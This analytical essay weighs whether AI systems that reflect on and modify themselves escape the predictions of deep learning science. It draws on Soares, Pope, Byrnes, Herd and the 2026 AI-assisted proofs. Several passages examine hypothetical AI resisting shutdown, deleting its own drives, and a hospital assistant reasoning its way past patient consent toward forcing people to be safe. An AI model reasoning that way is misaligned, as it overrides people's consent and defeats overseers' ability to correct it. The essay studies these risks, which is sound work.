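# Do AI systems that reflect on and modify themselves escape predictions drawn from their training?

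## The argument and the science it is aimed at

Deep learning science studies how and why neural networks learn what they learn. Its practitioners look for laws that predict the result of training, and some hope these laws will one day let developers predict, and even choose, the goals of very capable AI systems. One objection is that if a system can think about its own goals, rewrite itself or design its successors, those activities will determine how it behaves, and the tendencies of its original training procedure will no longer matter much. If the objection is right, a complete science of training could still fail to predict the most powerful systems, which are the ones people most want to predict.

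### Training and inductive bias

A neural network is a long chain of simple arithmetical operations whose results depend on a great many adjustable numbers, the weights. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients of a training run: the architecture (the layout of the chain), the data, the task, and the learning rule. The task takes the form of a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the data. The learning rule is usually some version of gradient descent. At each step a computer works out, for every weight, whether a small increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves all the weights a little way in the direction that lowers it:

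θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η ∇L(θ(t))

θ(t) stands for the weights after t steps, L for the loss, ∇L for the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η for the step size. Developers of language models typically run this procedure in stages. The network first learns to predict text from an enormous collection, then trains further ("fine-tuning") on smaller sets of examples or human judgments that developers have picked to make it useful and well behaved. The mechanisms in the weights form during training, without anyone writing them.

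A low loss does not show which mechanism a network has learned. Researchers often illustrate this by training a network to turn English statements into questions, such as "My walrus does move" into "Does my walrus move?" Two rules produce this result: move the first auxiliary verb to the front, or move the main clause's auxiliary verb to the front. The rules give different results for "My walrus who doesn't sing does move." The main-clause rule correctly gives "Does my walrus who doesn't sing move?", while the first-auxiliary rule gives "Doesn't my walrus who sing does move?", an error that *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees* (2024) uses as an example. If the training data contain only sentences for which the rules give the same result, both fit perfectly. *Sometimes I am a Tree* (2024) points out that a network that has learned the first-auxiliary rule will then score 100% on familiar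 kinds of sentence and 0% on the kind that distinguishes the rules.

Inductive bias is a learning method's tendency to settle on some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) traces the idea to a 1980 paper by Mitchell, who defined a bias as whatever decides between generalizations that the data leave open. Every learner needs one because logic alone guarantees no connection between seen and unseen cases, which is the starting point of *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026). The training data also influence which solution a network learns. In the grammar exercise, *Sometimes I am a Tree* found that networks came to prefer the main-clause rule when more of the training sentences had one clause nested in the middle of another. A developer who understood the bias and controlled the data could therefore,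 to some extent, choose which rule the network learned.

### What the science hopes to predict about goals

Goals raise the same difficulty as grammar. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2024) uses a working definition in which a network has goals if it internally represents possible outcomes and predictions about which actions lead to them, and consistently uses both to choose actions that it predicts will bring about a favored set of outcomes, which are its goals. The paper also describes an experiment in which an agent was rewarded for opening boxes, each of which required a key. Boxes outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was a good policy. In the test, keys outnumbered boxes, and the agent kept skillfully collecting keys it had no use for, which showed that its abilities had carried over to the new setting without the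 intended goal.

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) base their case for a science of training on gaps of this kind. Alignment here means the match between what an AI system pursues and what its developers intend. Developers now try to achieve it mostly by shaping the training data: demonstrations of good conduct, human preferences between answers, and responses written to fit a constitution. The data shape the network's internal mechanisms, which determine what the network does out of distribution (in situations unlike those met in training). Two networks with equal scores on the training set may compute their answers quite differently, and tests on familiar cases will not tell them apart. Assurance about unfamiliar cases therefore requires understanding how data produce mechanisms and how those mechanisms generalize.

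The paper also gives a reason to expect trouble when the data specify the right behavior perfectly. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed for a class of models that includes neural networks. Suppose that u is a simple but misaligned solution, and v a complex, aligned one that fits the data slightly better. After n training examples, the logarithm of the odds in favor of the region around u over the region around v is roughly

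[ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)] · n + [λ(v) − λ(u)] · log n

where ℓ is the average loss and λ a measure of complexity. The loss term favors the aligned solution and grows in proportion to n. The complexity term favors the misaligned one but grows only with log n. The simple solution therefore leads until n / log n exceeds the complexity gap divided by the loss gap. With a complexity gap of 10 and a loss gap of 0.01, to take invented figures, the aligned solution moves ahead after about 9,100 examples. Shrink the loss gap to 0.001 and it needs about 117,000. The gap will be small wherever the two solutions differ only in rare situations, and some of the situations that matter most for safety are rare.

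This result concerns ideal Bayesian learning, which differs from gradient descent. To support it, Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite a study in which transformers (the usual architecture of language models) learned a regression task. Training approached a simpler solution before settling on a more complex and more accurate one. The study is weak evidence about the values of a large model, but it does suggest that the effect also occurs outside the idealized theory.

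In *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) set the field three tasks of increasing difficulty: predict the outcome of training, intervene during training, and design training that reliably produces the desired properties. They write that predicting the loss is routine, but predicting behavior relevant to safety remains a challenge. Two recent studies give an idea of how much work remains.

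Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, trained models on one value at a time and measured how far each model then moved toward or away from 65 others. Similarity between the written descriptions of two values barely predicted these side effects (a rank correlation of 0.05, where 1 is perfect agreement). Similarity between the model's internal activity patterns for the two values, measured before that training, predicted them better, at 0.45. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tested whether an AI could read a fine-tuning dataset and forecast which kinds of misconduct it would cause. Their best method ranked a case where the misconduct appeared above one where it did not about 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Models forecasting how training would change their own behavior did worse than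 guessing.

Researchers have begun to predict how training will affect a model, but both studies measure the model straight after fine-tuning, on short test questions and scenarios. Neither follows a system that then spends weeks thinking about what it values. Predictions can also fail without such reflection. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects of training a model on documents about misaligned AI tended to disappear after later training for reasoning.

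### Reflection, self-modification and successors

Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues note the complication that an agent that learns by acting helps determine the data it learns from. The objection extends this influence to the agent itself, by three routes.

Reflection is a system's reasoning about its own goals, values and ways of thinking, and it may affect them. Seth Herd's 2025 essay *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default* gives the example of an agent sorting product reviews. The agent finishes a step, asks why it was doing that step, and traces the answer to the user's request. Normally it would stop there and hand over the results, but the habit of asking might lead it to ask why it follows users' requests at all. At this point the agent has thought about its goals but changed nothing.

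A system modifies itself when it makes a lasting change to its own weights, code, memory or standing instructions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, long-standing critics of current approaches to alignment, describe an example in *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In their example, an AI notices that it has a drive resembling curiosity, concludes that it would do better by explicitly calculating the value of new information, and removes the drive.

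A successor is a later AI system that an earlier one designs, trains or helps to train. Another supplement by the same authors, *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, describes a hypothetical AI, produced by gradient descent, that works out how to build a different and far more comprehensible kind of AI. The older system's weights may stay unchanged while the new system acts. Chen and colleagues already anticipate a milder version of this, recommending their forecasts especially for automated research in which AI systems run their own fine-tuning experiments with no human watching.

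### The argument in five premises

The objection is easier to test when its parts are separate. It combines claims that different authors have made for different purposes.

1. Beyond some level of ability, most of a system's gains come from its own thinking and research, not from gradient updates.
2. Such a system examines its own goals.
3. Examination can change those goals, and training does not fix where the examination ends.
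4. The system can make the change last, in itself or in its successors.
5. Deep learning science predicts only what gradient descent directly produces.

Therefore the findings of deep learning science do not predict the behavior of such a system.

Premise 1 is related to the "sharp left turn", Soares's 2022 term for a point at which an AI's abilities extend far beyond its training while its alignment does not. The conclusion does not strictly need the premise, since a system of modest ability that lastingly rewrote its own goals would pose the same problem. But the premise gives a reason to think that the share of a system's makeup that comes directly from training will keep shrinking.

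Herd's essay supports premise 2 by pointing out that an agent that may be serving the wrong parent goal has an ordinary practical reason to find out what the parent goal is. Yudkowsky and Soares base part of their argument for premise 3 on people they know who trace their personal philosophy to a thought they had on a particular day in early childhood. These people doubt that the same thought would have come a few days later, or had the same effect if it had. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that small twists in an AI's early thinking might matter as much. The comparison makes the premise plausible but doesn't show that it holds for AI systems, which can, for one thing, go over the same question thousands of times.

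Under premise 4, a passing conclusion becomes a lasting trait. A notes file that the agent reads every morning might be enough for this. Ngo and colleagues assume, for simplicity, that training ends before deployment begins and that nothing updates the system afterwards. Premise 4 contradicts that assumption.

Premise 5 is about the science rather than the systems. Simon and colleagues accept that their theory, like every branch of physics, will break down outside some range of conditions. They expect this in small-scale, handcrafted or otherwise special cases. Premise 5 implies that the theory would also break down for the most capable systems. The 2023 essay *Science of Deep Learning more tractably addresses the Sharp Left Turn*, by a writer using the name NickGabs, argues the opposite. It says future systems will probably still be neural networks, so general findings about neural networks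 should apply to them even if today's alignment techniques do not. A reader's comment on the essay objects that human values must also survive when a trained network writes a system that isn't a neural network, such as a hand-coded search program.

The argument has two weak points. The first is the word "can" in premises 3 and 4. If reflection can change a system's goals, it follows only that predictions from training may fail. Showing that they do fail requires the stronger claim that reflection usually changes goals, and by enough to matter. The second is the word "directly" in premise 5. Gradient descent produces whatever examines the system's goals, at least at the outset, so the main reply to the argument is that a science of training might cover that examination too.

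### Three strengths of the conclusion

People who say that reflective systems "escape" predictions from training may mean any of three things, and evidence against one may not count against the others.

The boldest claim is that training does not determine the behavior. Taken literally, this is hard to defend, because a network computes its outputs from its weights, its inputs and perhaps some random numbers, and the weights came from training. A more defensible version is that what a system meets and discovers after training affects its final goals more than differences in training do. To test this, researchers could let many copies of one model reflect at length under varied conditions, do the same with differently trained models, and check whether copies of the same model end up differing as much from one another as from the other models.

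A more moderate conclusion is that training and later events together determine the behavior, but nobody can predict it from training. The reasoning of Yudkowsky and Soares supports this better than it supports the bold claim. In their account, an AI uses its current preferences to choose its future ones, so its final preferences depend on its initial ones, but slight initial differences lead to vastly different results. Weather is similar. It follows physical laws, and a forecast for a given afternoon two months away is still worthless, yet anyone can predict that July in Paris will be warmer than January. Simon and colleagues want a theory of coarse, aggregate quantities rather than details. Even if the details of a reflective system's final goals can't be predicted, it remains an open question whether some broad feature, such as an aversion to deceiving people, can be.

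The mildest conclusion is that the behavior is predictable, but by some other science. The usual candidate is agent foundations, the study of idealized agents, which often assumes little more than that an agent picks the actions it expects to have the best results by its own standards. Yudkowsky and Soares make this type of forecast about an AI that wants to bake cheesecakes 300 meters tall. They predict that when it reflects, it will notice that wanting such cheesecakes leads to such cheesecakes, and will therefore keep the goal. The forecast doesn't depend on gradient descent, but it assumes the AI already has this goal. Deep learning science is trying to predict which goal a system holds when it starts to reflect. On this reading, prediction requires both sciences, and the objection is only that a science of training is not enough by itself. Proponents of that science have already granted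 this. *SLT for AI Safety*, a 2025 follow-up to *You Are What You Eat*, says that progress in the theory would not guarantee safety on its own.

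## Gains in ability that do not come from gradient descent

Premise 1 is the claim that very capable systems will make most of their further gains through their own thinking and research. Soares made the best-known case for it in two 2022 posts, both mainly about alignment. He argued that ability will grow by some route other than gradient updates, and that alignment will not grow with it. The first claim could be true without the second, and the first alone would not undermine a science of training, provided that a system's goals stayed as training had left them.

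### The attractor and its free parameter

Soares begins by predicting that at some point a system will generalize well enough to master fields such as physics, bioengineering and psychology without explicit training for its most skilled feats. Humans similarly reached the Moon without generations of selection for rocket engineering.

Soares expects this because he thinks good reasoning is an attractor, a state that a learner tends toward from many starting points. Systems trained on quite different tasks learn the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, because those lessons rest on a simple logical structure. He compares them to the laws of arithmetic, which hold for anything one might count. But this attractor doesn't determine a system's goals. Accurate beliefs and sound plans are as useful to a system that wants to make diamonds as to one that wants to help its users, and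 nothing pulls a system's goals toward the ones its developers intended with similar strength.

Soares then argues that as a system comes to reason well, it will lose alignment that had looked secure. He imagines a company, OpenMind, that trains a system in many games and simulations. The system pursues objectives that its operators describe in English, lets certain characters remove it from a game, and answers moral dilemmas well, so OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. Once the system can plan far outside its training, it can see that a shutdown would interfere with almost anything it might be trying to do. Soares expects this reasoning to override its trained willingness to be removed, as arithmetic replaced old mistakes in sums. He refuses in advance to count good answers to moral questions as evidence against his view, which makes it hard to test on existing models. He allows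 that a technical understanding of intelligence could undermine his view.

Soares says the sharp left turn does not require recursive self-improvement, though readers often equate the two. In recursive self-improvement, an AI redesigns itself and the improved version does the same again. Humans lack the understanding and control of their own minds to do this, yet they surpassed the other animals. So a system could satisfy premise 1 while its weights and code stayed as training left them.

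A later review of the post, *Sharp Left Turn*, places the turn inside training instead. Early on, a network may be a loose collection of heuristics that together roughly pursue some goal. A more coherent, goal-directed mechanism would perform better, so gradient updates favor it. They do not specifically favor one that keeps the heuristics' goal, because the new mechanism stores its goal differently and can score just as well with another. If the turn happens this way, gradient descent alone produces it and premise 1 is unnecessary. The problem would then be one of training dynamics, which deep learning science studies.

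### The exchange with Hebbar

Soares expects more than this. In the second post, he argues with imagined versions of other researchers and warns that he may be misrepresenting them. The imagined Vivek Hebbar objects that every gradient update carries some information about how to succeed and some about what the trainers value, so developers with a perfect measure of good outcomes could keep training until the system was both capable and aligned.

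Soares answers that this assumes all of the system's cognitive gains come from training. He expects many to come from elsewhere, just as much of what modern humans can do comes from their culture and textbooks rather than their genomes. He thinks these gains can compound, making a system more capable without making it more aligned. In a dialogue with an imagined Ryan Greenblatt, he also worries that if a dangerous new ability did not come from gradient descent, further gradient updates may not fix the misalignment it exposes, at least not easily or quickly.

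The disagreement is about what share of future gains will come from weight updates. Soares does not estimate this share, and his only precedent is human culture.

*Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* (2026), an essay from the company Goodfire AI, describes gains of this kind on a much smaller scale. In its example, a flaw in the training data has taught a model that answers to logarithm problems nearly always begin with a 2. When the model is later used to simulate a suspension bridge in a storm, it follows this instinct and the simulation fails. The model then finds the error and ignores the instinct on its next attempt, without any intervention from a trainer or change to its weights.

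A flaw in a model's values has no such remedy. If training for niceness instead produces a desire to seem nice and to make people psychologically dependent, the model may notice this about itself, but whether it wants to change depends on what it already values. No external failure, such as a collapsing bridge, would show it that those values are wrong. The essay argues that the inductive bias toward simple solutions also helps ability more than values during training. General ability lowers almost any loss, so a model accidentally trained on Spanish Wikipedia instead of weather records still ends up knowing more. Training for human values leaves much less room for error.

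The logarithm example convincingly shows better performance, but only on one task, and Premise 1 requires gains that last. If the session ends and nobody stores the correction, the next copy of the model will make the same mistake.

### What human evolution shows

Human history is the only case in which such gains lasted and became enormous. Natural selection favors inclusive genetic fitness, roughly an organism's success at spreading its genes, including through relatives. Apes eat because they are hungry and mate because it feels good, and they cannot reason about fitness to do either. Humans can, but they still enjoy good food for its own sake and have invented condoms. Soares points out that clever people are eager to make their beliefs more accurate, but hardly any want to replace the pleasure of a meal with a calculation about reproduction. In his view, human ability generalized but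 "alignment" with fitness did not.

Quintin Pope (2023), in *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?*, accepts that human abilities leapt ahead and attributes the leap to a peculiarity of evolution. Animals learn throughout their lives but pass on only their genes, not what they learned. Pope supposes that a brain makes two updates a second over a 20-year generation, or about 1.2 billion updates for each round of selection. Culture let people pass on some of their learning. Even if only one part in 10,000 is passed on, culture would advance about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

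AI developers do not waste learning in this way, because they put most of their computation into one big training run and keep the result. Pope argues that to reproduce the jump in human ability for the same reasons, a developer would have to build an inner learner whose objective leaves out human values, give it billions of times the optimization power of the outer process, and let it run without supervision. Nobody would do this even if they cared only about ability, because it would use computing power so inefficiently.

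Pope also rejects the lesson about goals, that evolution trained humans in one environment and their behavior stopped serving fitness when they were deployed in another. Human brains keep learning from birth, so ancient and modern people are the products of two different training runs, on different data. Comparing them is therefore little evidence of what a single trained network does out of distribution.

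Pope's account of the size of the human jump is persuasive, but AI may have a similar bottleneck. A language model can work something out over a long session and lose it when the session ends, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. By Pope's own reasoning, progress should speed up once such learning accumulates, but far less than it did for humans, because developers already put so much computation directly into the weights. One reader of the essay also objected that humans seem to have made a second leap once enough people with modern minds had come together. The reader suspected that the explanation lies more in general facts about human intelligence than in the mechanism Pope describes.

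Pope allows that AI systems might progress rapidly by contributing to AI research, or by seeking out training data that gives them new abilities, for instance by running a very fast cycle of biological experiments. He expects alignment to survive both. He lists eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in capability, and predicts no catastrophic interference between any technique and any advance. For example, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of answers guide further training, should work about as well on a model trained with a better balance of size and data. His prediction is reasonable for the advances on the list, which include more efficient arithmetic and improved optimizers, but none of them resembles a system that learns by doing its own research for months.

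He is more worried about a system that repeatedly refines its own training data. A model's values come much more from its data than from its architecture, so such a system could drift away from human values through strange feedback loops. This case neither clearly satisfies nor clearly violates premise 1, because the gains would come through gradient descent but the system would choose the data. A science that maps data to behavior would still apply, as long as somebody could predict what data the system would choose.

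### Generation, selection and accumulation

Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, agrees with Pope that evolution is a poor model of AI training. He prefers to compare the genome to a developer's code and a human lifetime to a training run. But he thinks Pope has explained only part of how human knowledge grows.

His own starting point is a group of mathematicians locked in a building for a month with pens and paper. They come out knowing more mathematics than when they went in, though nobody has given them any new data. Byrnes calls this autonomous learning and says it takes three ingredients:

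- **Generation:** producing new ideas and passing them on.
- **Selection:** keeping the ideas that are true or useful and dropping the rest.
- **Accumulation:** building further ideas on the ones that survived, without limit.

Natural selection has all three ingredients, and so does science. According to Byrnes, Pope focuses on generation in the essay, arguing that humans pass on ideas at far higher bandwidth than other animals and that language models resemble humans in this. A system with only the first ingredient still needs people to supply the other two, or it accumulates nonsense. In early 2025, Byrnes judged that no public model had all three to any significant degree. A person who sees that a belief makes no sense can discard it permanently, and a scientific community can correct its textbooks. A model could do something similar only within its context window, the limited text it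 can consider at once, or when its developers retrained it.

Selection can work in two ways. One is to consult new evidence from outside, by running an experiment or asking a reliable judge. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, learned chess this way, using a built-in simulator that tracked each game and detected checkmate, which gave the program unlimited, perfectly accurate feedback. The other way is what Byrnes calls discernment, an internal sense of whether an idea is plausible, elegant and consistent with what one already knows. Evolution selects using only outside evidence. Mathematicians built their subject mostly on discernment, long before computers could check proofs, and their discernment improved with practice.

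The distinction affects how far an AI could progress without anyone noticing. Pope treats outside data as the bottleneck, and Byrnes takes this to mean that observers could gauge a system's progress by counting its experiments and training runs. Byrnes thinks this is badly wrong because progress also depends on discernment, which he compares to an engine and steering wheel, with outside evidence as the fuel. In any field, some scientists get far more lasting progress out of each measurement than others, and often the data are already in published papers but nobody has analyzed them well.

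Byrnes himself raises the objection that the fields without abundant ground truth, such as moral philosophy, law and military strategy, look very much like the fields that have made little progress in fifty years. He thinks this is partly true but much too strong as stated. The objection is a more serious problem for premise 1 than he allows. If discernment tends to go astray without outside checks, a system's own thinking will greatly improve its abilities in mathematics and programming, but perhaps not by much in ethics or politics.

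In a discussion below the essay, Byrnes distinguishes autonomous learning from scaling and from AI research by AI systems, which people confuse with it. Humans went from stone tools to nuclear weapons with basically the same brains they had 100,000 years ago, so their progress did not come from scaling. Nor did it come from the human counterpart of AI systems doing AI research, which would be early people breeding cleverer children. This supports Soares's denial that the turn requires recursive self-improvement. A system that keeps discovering things also keeps giving itself options it never had in training, as humans did when they invented contraception and video games. Researchers would then need deep learning science to predict how a network behaves out of distribution, in situations that the network itself produces and that nobody can sample beforehand.

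### Does alignment travel further than ability?

Even a system that learns in this way might keep its goals. Beren Millidge (2024), in *Alignment Likely Generalizes Further Than Capabilities*, argues that the ability to judge outcomes is easier to acquire than the ability to bring them about, and should generalize further. Reward models, which score a system's answers during reinforcement learning from human feedback, are one piece of evidence. They are often just a small network, or even a single layer, on top of a large general model, and they are easier to train than the abilities of the model underneath. Byrnes gives the example that he has no idea how to make a super-plague but is firmly against making one. If people can give an AI preferences at all, they can give it preferences about things that nobody yet knows how to do.

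A reward model can use a single layer to extract many of the distinctions people care about from a large model, which is good evidence that the large model already represents them. It is weaker evidence about plans unlike any that people have rated. A system may also be able to tell what people would approve of without caring about it, and Soares has this possibility in mind when he dismisses good answers to moral questions.

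Byrnes points to the same gap. Millidge's argument works if the system is robustly motivated to be helpful or obedient, but Byrnes asks whether that motivation would survive repeated rounds of new ideas and options. He considers three reasons for optimism.

People might stay involved and clarify their preferences whenever something new comes up. Byrnes agrees that people use current models this way, but does not expect this to last once systems can run the whole process by themselves.

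The system might instead use its abilities only for its task, such as protein folding, and never to work out how best to satisfy its own drives. Byrnes asks how to ensure this. He mentions Soares's view that open-ended learning requires a system to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider what it is and what it wants. Byrnes isn't sure he accepts that, and he calls the step neither fine by default nor doomed.

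Lastly, developers might set the system's explicit goal directly, using tools that read its internal concepts. Byrnes leans pessimistic about this because the goal would have to hold through unlimited upheavals in the system's understanding, which has no historical precedent.

Two of his readers thought he had understated the optimists' case. One observed that developers give AI models a far more detailed specification than evolution gave humans: case law, philosophy and millions of anecdotes with other people's reactions attached, whereas our genes supply only some crude drives. The other argued that goals generalize better when they rest on concepts rather than on simple sensations such as sweetness. Both points weaken the comparison with condoms and ice cream, but neither covers what happens when the system revises the concepts its goals rest on.

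### The mathematics of 2026

Byrnes's statement that AI had not autonomously proved any long-standing mathematical conjecture was true when he wrote his essay, but it no longer is. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, recounts six months of results. In May 2026 an OpenAI model resolved the Erdős unit distance conjecture. In September OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium problems. Awan (2026), in *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?*, reports that OpenAI's agents took 88 hours and built on earlier human research. In October OpenAI released hundreds of results at once.

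On November 20, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero, which helps mathematicians estimate how often prime numbers occur. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and two independent tools had confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, ran the proof through several separately written proof checkers, which accepted it.

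Much of this must have come from gradient descent. In *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Torres (2026) reports that the number theorist Filippo Nuccio said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and a model learns such a literature largely by training on it. Developers also train models to reason by giving them problems with known answers and reinforcing the reasoning that reaches those answers.

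But the proof itself was not in any model's training data. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Alpöge's timeline, which runs from October 6 to November 16 and starts with an idea that OpenAI had announced. Alpöge steered the work toward a promising analogy with a simpler setting, after which, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line." The argument links many copies of a certain transformation in a chain, and Alpöge singles out Claude's suggestion to use a chain of length √X for a sum over the prime powers up to X. This looks like discernment in Byrnes's sense, since a proof checker can reject a faulty proof but can't identify which half-formed idea is worth weeks of work.

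Human guidance makes it harder to attribute the gains to the model, though less so for some of the other results. According to Torres, *Quanta Magazine* contrasted Alpöge's months of expert-guided work with OpenAI's October release, in which most results came from a single prompt. For those results, the model had to direct its own work.

Proof checkers can supply verdicts during training, guide the search for a proof, and certify the final result. Certification adds nothing to the system's ability, but the other two uses might add a lot. They now apply much more widely than in early 2025 because translating mathematics into Lean takes much less work. *A famous 129-page proof became 13 million lines of code* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that Claude took 11 days to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean with limited human guidance. Machines are becoming able to get an external check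 at any time in large parts of mathematics where people once had to rely on judgment.

Dividing the credit into percentages is probably a mistake, because the contributions multiply more than they add. Neither a weak model with 88 hours nor a strong one with a second would make any progress. Researchers could learn more from a controlled comparison in which they give several versions of a model the same problem, vary how long each has to think, and allow Lean in only half of the runs. If extra training raised the success rate much more than extra thinking time did, that would support Hebbar's side of the exchange.

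Solving a problem is also different from becoming more able. Claude could have found the proof without any change to its weights. The lasting gain is a library of checked mathematics that people and later models can build on, much like the textbooks in Soares's comparison. Once developers train a new model on that library, the gain will reach the weights through gradient descent. The 2026 results therefore show that thinking at run time can produce important knowledge that training did not contain, but not that most of a system's gains come this way, as premise 1 requires.

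The episode does count against the hope that people will stay in the loop, because mathematicians accepted the proof before anyone understood it. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide written with the help of three AI systems, reduces the hypothesis to thirteen further statements but proves none of them outright. This lack of understanding is tolerable in mathematics because people can rely on Lean's check of the proof until they understand it.

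Opinions differ on how far this ability extends. Yudkowsky, whom Mowshowitz quotes, expects the methods to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test," including making better AI. Williams thinks the ability may stay within abstract fields such as mathematics and coding, and that a model able to prove the Riemann hypothesis might still struggle to plan a wedding. Even on Yudkowsky's view, the gains are largest where a test exists, and nobody has a test that a system could use to check whether its goals are right.

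## How reasoning about goals can change them

Premise 2 is that a very capable system examines its own goals. Premise 3 is that this examination can change the goals, and that training does not determine what they become. Writers on AI risk have described five mechanisms that could cause such a change, and a single example makes them easier to compare.

In *LLM AGI may reason about its goals and discover misalignments by default*, Seth Herd imagines a near-future agent nicknamed SuperClaude, which works through long tasks like a smart and focused person, catches some of its own mistakes and remembers some of its conclusions. Its developers trained it to be helpful, harmless and honest. Herd assumes that this training went well, so the agent has kind thoughts and no hidden agenda in its weights. Any trouble must therefore come from its later reasoning.

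Suppose a hospital group asks this assistant to reduce falls among patients, and the assistant starts to reason about what being "harmless" would require if it ran the whole group. During training, being harmless mostly meant declining to do things, such as explaining how to make a poison. Two rules fit that training equally well. One is to do no harm yourself, and the other is to let as little harm happen as possible. In a chat window they nearly always lead to the same answer, as the two grammar rules do for simple sentences, but in a hospital they can conflict. Many patients fall because they get up without help. The staff could prevent most of these falls by keeping patients in bed against their will, which the first rule forbids but the second might require.

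### Asking why

The first mechanism comes from a conversation between Soares and Holden Karnofsky. In late 2022, Soares told Karnofsky that his drafts for a series of essays on AI risk left out a key difficulty. *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes their disagreement in terms both men accepted. They considered a deliberately mild training method in which developers take a language model about 1,000 times the size of GPT-3 and use about ten episodes of reinforcement learning to make it imitate one alignment researcher, Alice. Both agreed that a perfect imitation of Alice would be safe.

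Soares thinks the imitation will go wrong when Alice's plan runs out. Say she has decoded every neuron in a network and isn't sure what to do next. A model that has learned only her surface habits might decode the first neuron again, or write a lot of words that lead nowhere. To continue as she would, it needs the habits that get her through such moments: asking what she is really trying to do and why, clearing obstacles, and keeping her options open. Soares doubts that a system can limit the first habit to its research plans, because adjusting an agenda to fit a larger goal is hard to separate from revising that goal so that it feels more satisfying. The system can do this without changing its own code, in the same way that a philosophically inclined person decides she never really cared about X, only about Y. Developers can't simply remove the habit, because the system needs it to make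 progress beyond its training.

One reader of the discussion described spending several weeks trying to prove that a certain distribution had a specific form, then becoming convinced that it didn't. So they asked why they had wanted the result and how else they could get the same benefit. If an AI were asked to work out corrigibility, the property of accepting correction from people, and found the original definition impossible to satisfy, the same reasoning would lead it to look for another way to get what it wanted. If its real goal is only a rough copy of the one its developers intended, loopholes are most likely where the two goals differ.

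The hospital assistant might go through a similar sequence. It asks patients to ring for a nurse before they get up, but they don't ring. It wanted them to ring to prevent falls, so it considers bed alarms, rails and sedatives instead. Rails and sedatives raise the question of consent, and the assistant asks why it wanted consent. If it answers that patients usually know best what will hurt them, then consent stops mattering whenever the assistant knows better. Each step is reasonable, but the assistant now treats consent as a means to an end rather than a limit on what it may do.

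Karnofsky doubts that research requires this much reflection. He can picture a system that is "dumb in many ways" and not particularly reflective, yet does alignment research of almost any quality. He suspects this is the more important of his two disagreements with Soares. If he agreed with Soares about research, he would expect the system to end up so far from its training that its good behavior would be much less likely to last. The reader quoted above takes a middle position, arguing that backing out of a wrong idea is necessary but fairly quick, and that most of the time goes into finding the right idea among a vast number of possibilities.

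Soares was about 85% confident, but he gave a weak basis for that figure. He said his confidence came from playing both sides of an imaginary game, in which one player proposes a way for the AI to go wrong after training and the other names a training example that would have prevented it. He also said that each of them seemed to expect to win.

Karnofsky proposed that Soares should change his mind if AI systems trained by roughly the methods of 2023 made the largest contribution to a respectable alignment paper, showed little sign of reflecting or reconciling conflicting goals, and no disaster followed. He proposed that he should change his own mind if AI systems were often the lead authors of work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* but produced nothing comparable on alignment. Soares expected disputes about which papers counted.

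The mathematical results of 2026 somewhat support Karnofsky's view, since they show that a model can do original research at the highest level on a goal somebody else has set. But a theorem is an unusually fixed goal. A mathematician can work on proving the Riemann hypothesis without asking what it is for, while an alignment researcher has to decide what would count as success.

The way developers train agents further supports Premise 2. Herd points out that developers teach agents to reason about subgoals and about what a user meant, and that no sharp line separates these from the agent's top-level goals. Training does penalize an agent for abandoning its task halfway, but this pressure fades as the behavior becomes rare. The agent therefore learns only about as much resistance to abandoning its task as the training tasks required, and a stronger push after deployment could overcome it.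 Developers could also train a system never to examine its top-level goals. Herd compares this to a dike that is bound to burst, because the skills needed to model any complicated system are almost the same as those needed to notice this gap in its own thinking, though he hopes his intuition is mistaken.

Premise 2 therefore looks likely for agents that run long, open-ended projects, but it is much less certain for systems that work on well-specified problems, even difficult ones.

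### Imagining larger situations

Reasoning also lets a system consider situations it has never met. People do this on a small scale, as when someone who is asked for five dollars wonders what to do the next hundred times. Herd observes that people seldom ask how their values would apply if they ran the world, because the question isn't very relevant to them. It might be relevant to a sufficiently capable AI. Each imagined situation is like a new test item, possibly far outside the system's training, and the system may act on its answer.

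The assistant's question about running the hospital group is an example. In training it could always safely decline, but the head of a hospital group can't, because refusing to approve a budget also hurts somebody. The assistant must therefore choose between two rules that had never conflicted before. Herd lists conclusions it might reach, including that harmlessness outranks everything else and requires "forcing humans to be safe." Among the stranger possibilities, it might decide that honesty comes first and set out to spread the truth even if nobody is listening, or that people are inefficient recipients of its help and should be phased out.

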